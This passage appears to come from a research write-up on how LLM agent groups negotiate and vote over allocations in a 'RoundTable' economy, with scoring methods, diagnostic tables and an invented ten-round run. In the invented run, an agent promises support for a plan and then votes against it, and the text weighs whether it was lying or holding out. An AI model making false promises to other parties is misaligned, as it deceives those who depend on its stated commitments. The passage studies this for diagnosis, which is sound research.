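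Labels assigned by a language model need more caution. Yao and colleagues found "coordination withdrawal", in which an agent retreats to a safe but poor option, in 66.4 percent of suboptimal rounds and 11.9 percent of optimal ones. The labelling instructions require that a better plan was available, so the label should rarely apply to an optimal round, whatever effect withdrawal has. An experimenter who wants to know whether withdrawal causes bad deals should hide the outcome from the model that assigns the labels.

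### Tracing the proposals

RoundTable's proposals are complete allocations, so the software can score each one without interpreting language. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *MASTraceBench*. They compared each agent's first and last proposals with the team's final answer.

Suppose a team plans routes for three robots, and its final plan gets two of them to their goals. If each agent's first plan got only one robot to its goal, the team improved on all of those plans. If one agent's first plan got all three to their goals, the team had a better plan and didn't use it. If that plan was still among the agents' last proposals, the team dropped it when choosing the final answer.

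Across six tasks, with Qwen3-32B in the main experiments, final answers rarely beat the best first proposal. Discussion tended to pull weak proposals up toward the strongest one, which sometimes got worse. One task was a negotiation over items with private values. When agents debated and then voted, the team's decision beat its best first proposal in 4.0 percent of cases and fell below it in 24.5 percent. When agents instead judged individual claims rather than whole proposals, these figures were 11.2 and 15.2 percent.

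The best of three first proposals is partly luck, so we should expect some decline afterward. Each team in the negotiation task also represented one side, so its members wanted the same thing. The percentages therefore don't predict what RoundTable agents would do, but the scoring method is well suited to RoundTable too.

The experimenter can then split RoundTable's shortfall into value that no proposal captured and value that the group found but didn't keep. Erdogan and colleagues did the same in their trading game.

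### What may not carry over

In the project game, two agents can't outvote a third, so the coalitions that majority voting allows can't form. The game also rewards agents after every round, so an agent that repeats a mediocre deal still earns something each time. A RoundTable agent gains nothing by settling early and risks little by proposing a change, so anchoring is harder to justify unless the agent expects that a new vote might shut it out.

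In the project game, an agent that is one unit short can lose an entire run, while a Cobb-Douglas group can miss the exact optimum by several units and lose almost nothing. The share of rounds that hit the optimum is therefore a useful measure in the project game but a poor one here.

The choice of models matters too. In tests by Yao and colleagues, which didn't include flagship models, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8 percent together under strong conflict, but only 63.7 and 68.2 percent with copies of themselves. Each group in RoundTable is made up of copies of a single model, so it would be worth testing whether mixed groups do better there as well.

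### Signatures in the Cobb-Douglas economy

In the main RoundTable economy, the final scores already narrow down the explanation. The percentages follow from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Final result | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| About 63%, fairness near 1 | An even split | Whether anyone named a favourite good |
| About 63%, low fairness | Unequal shares with no trade, or one agent owning everything | Whether each agent has the same share of every good |
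| 80 to 92%, fairness near 1 | The right trades, but too small | Whether anyone proposed larger ones |
| About 86%, one agent at zero | A coalition of two | Who proposed it and who voted for it |
| About 92%, fairness near 0.4 | One agent took nearly all the gains | Whether it replaced fairer offers with extractive ones |
| Zero, nothing approved | No agreement | How the votes were divided |
| Zero, an allocation approved | Full specialisation | Whether anyone calculated its own utility |

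The second row holds because the total is 100 whenever each agent has the same share of every good, whatever the agents prefer.

These signatures apply to single runs, not to averages across runs. If half the runs end at the even split and half at the joint optimum, the average score is about 82 percent, almost the same as if every group had settled on 50/25/25. The experimenter should also check that the final allocation uses up all the goods, since a group that leaves some unassigned can get almost any score.

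A group may fail to agree because of how the ballot works. Under RoundTable's versions of majority and unanimous voting, each agent can vote for only one option. The software merges identical proposals but not similar ones, so three agents can split their votes among proposals close to 80/10/10 and approve none of them.

*RoundTable* reports enough to diagnose some of its results. Under unanimous voting, total utility stayed the same in 93 percent of rounds, so it changed 0.7 times per run on average. A first agreement counts as a change, and 62 percent of the groups reached one, which leaves only about 0.08 changes per run for improving a deal. These groups hardly ever revised an agreement, which looks like anchoring, although a single agent could also have blocked each revision.

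Groups under majority voting, by contrast, kept replacing deals without improving their total. The total changed almost three times per run, but it averaged 79.9 percent of the optimum after three rounds and 79.6 percent after ten. A prompt that urges these groups to reconsider would therefore probably not help.

### An invented run

In the following invented run, three agents vote by majority rule, and agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer goods 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Each allocation is written as the amount every agent gets of its favourite good, followed by the amounts it gets of the other two.

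| Round | Messages | Proposals and votes | Allocation in force | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents greet each other and promise to be fair. | All three propose and approve the even split. | 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 63.2% |
| 2 | Agent 1 names its favourite good and asks for the others'. | Nobody makes a new proposal. | 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 63.2% |
| 3 | Agents 2 and 3 answer truthfully. | Agent 1 proposes 50/25/25 and agent 3 proposes 80/10/10. Agents 1 and 2 vote for the first. | 50/25/25 | 82.5% |
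| 4 | Agent 2 writes that it will support agent 3's plan. | Agents 1 and 2 vote to keep the current allocation. | 50/25/25 | 82.5% |
| 5–10 | The agents repeat that the deal is fair. | Nobody makes a new proposal. | 50/25/25 | 82.5% |

The final score and perfect fairness match the third row of the signature table, where the trades are right but too small. The group improved on its first proposals, which all scored 63.2 percent. But agent 3 proposed the joint optimum in round three, and its plan stayed on the ballot until the end. The group could therefore have avoided the whole 17.5-point shortfall by adopting that plan.

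Missing information is an unlikely cause, because every agent had named its favourite good and one had worked out the best allocation. The agents also had no conflict of interest over the final step, which would have raised each one's utility from 43.5 to 52.8. Agents 1 and 2 voted against their own interests, agent 2 after promising the opposite vote.

Agent 2's private reasoning from round four should show why it voted no. If the agent wrote that 10 units of two goods is too little and that the current deal is more balanced, it judged the plan by its appearance and never calculated its utility. If it calculated a utility of 52.8 and voted no in the hope of getting more, it was holding out. If it was already privately planning to vote no before it sent the message, it was lying when it made the promise.

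In the first case, the experimenter could confirm the diagnosis by running more groups in which the only change is that each voter sees its own utility under every option. If those groups adopt 80/10/10, miscalculation was the problem.

Even remedies that seem obviously helpful are worth testing. In a small test under strong conflict, Yao and colleagues told Qwen and Sonnet agents to begin by sharing their project details, and the share of rounds that reached the optimum rose from 20.7 to 28.8 percent. When they instead told the agents to think about what their partner wanted, the share fell from 20.7 to 16.3 percent.
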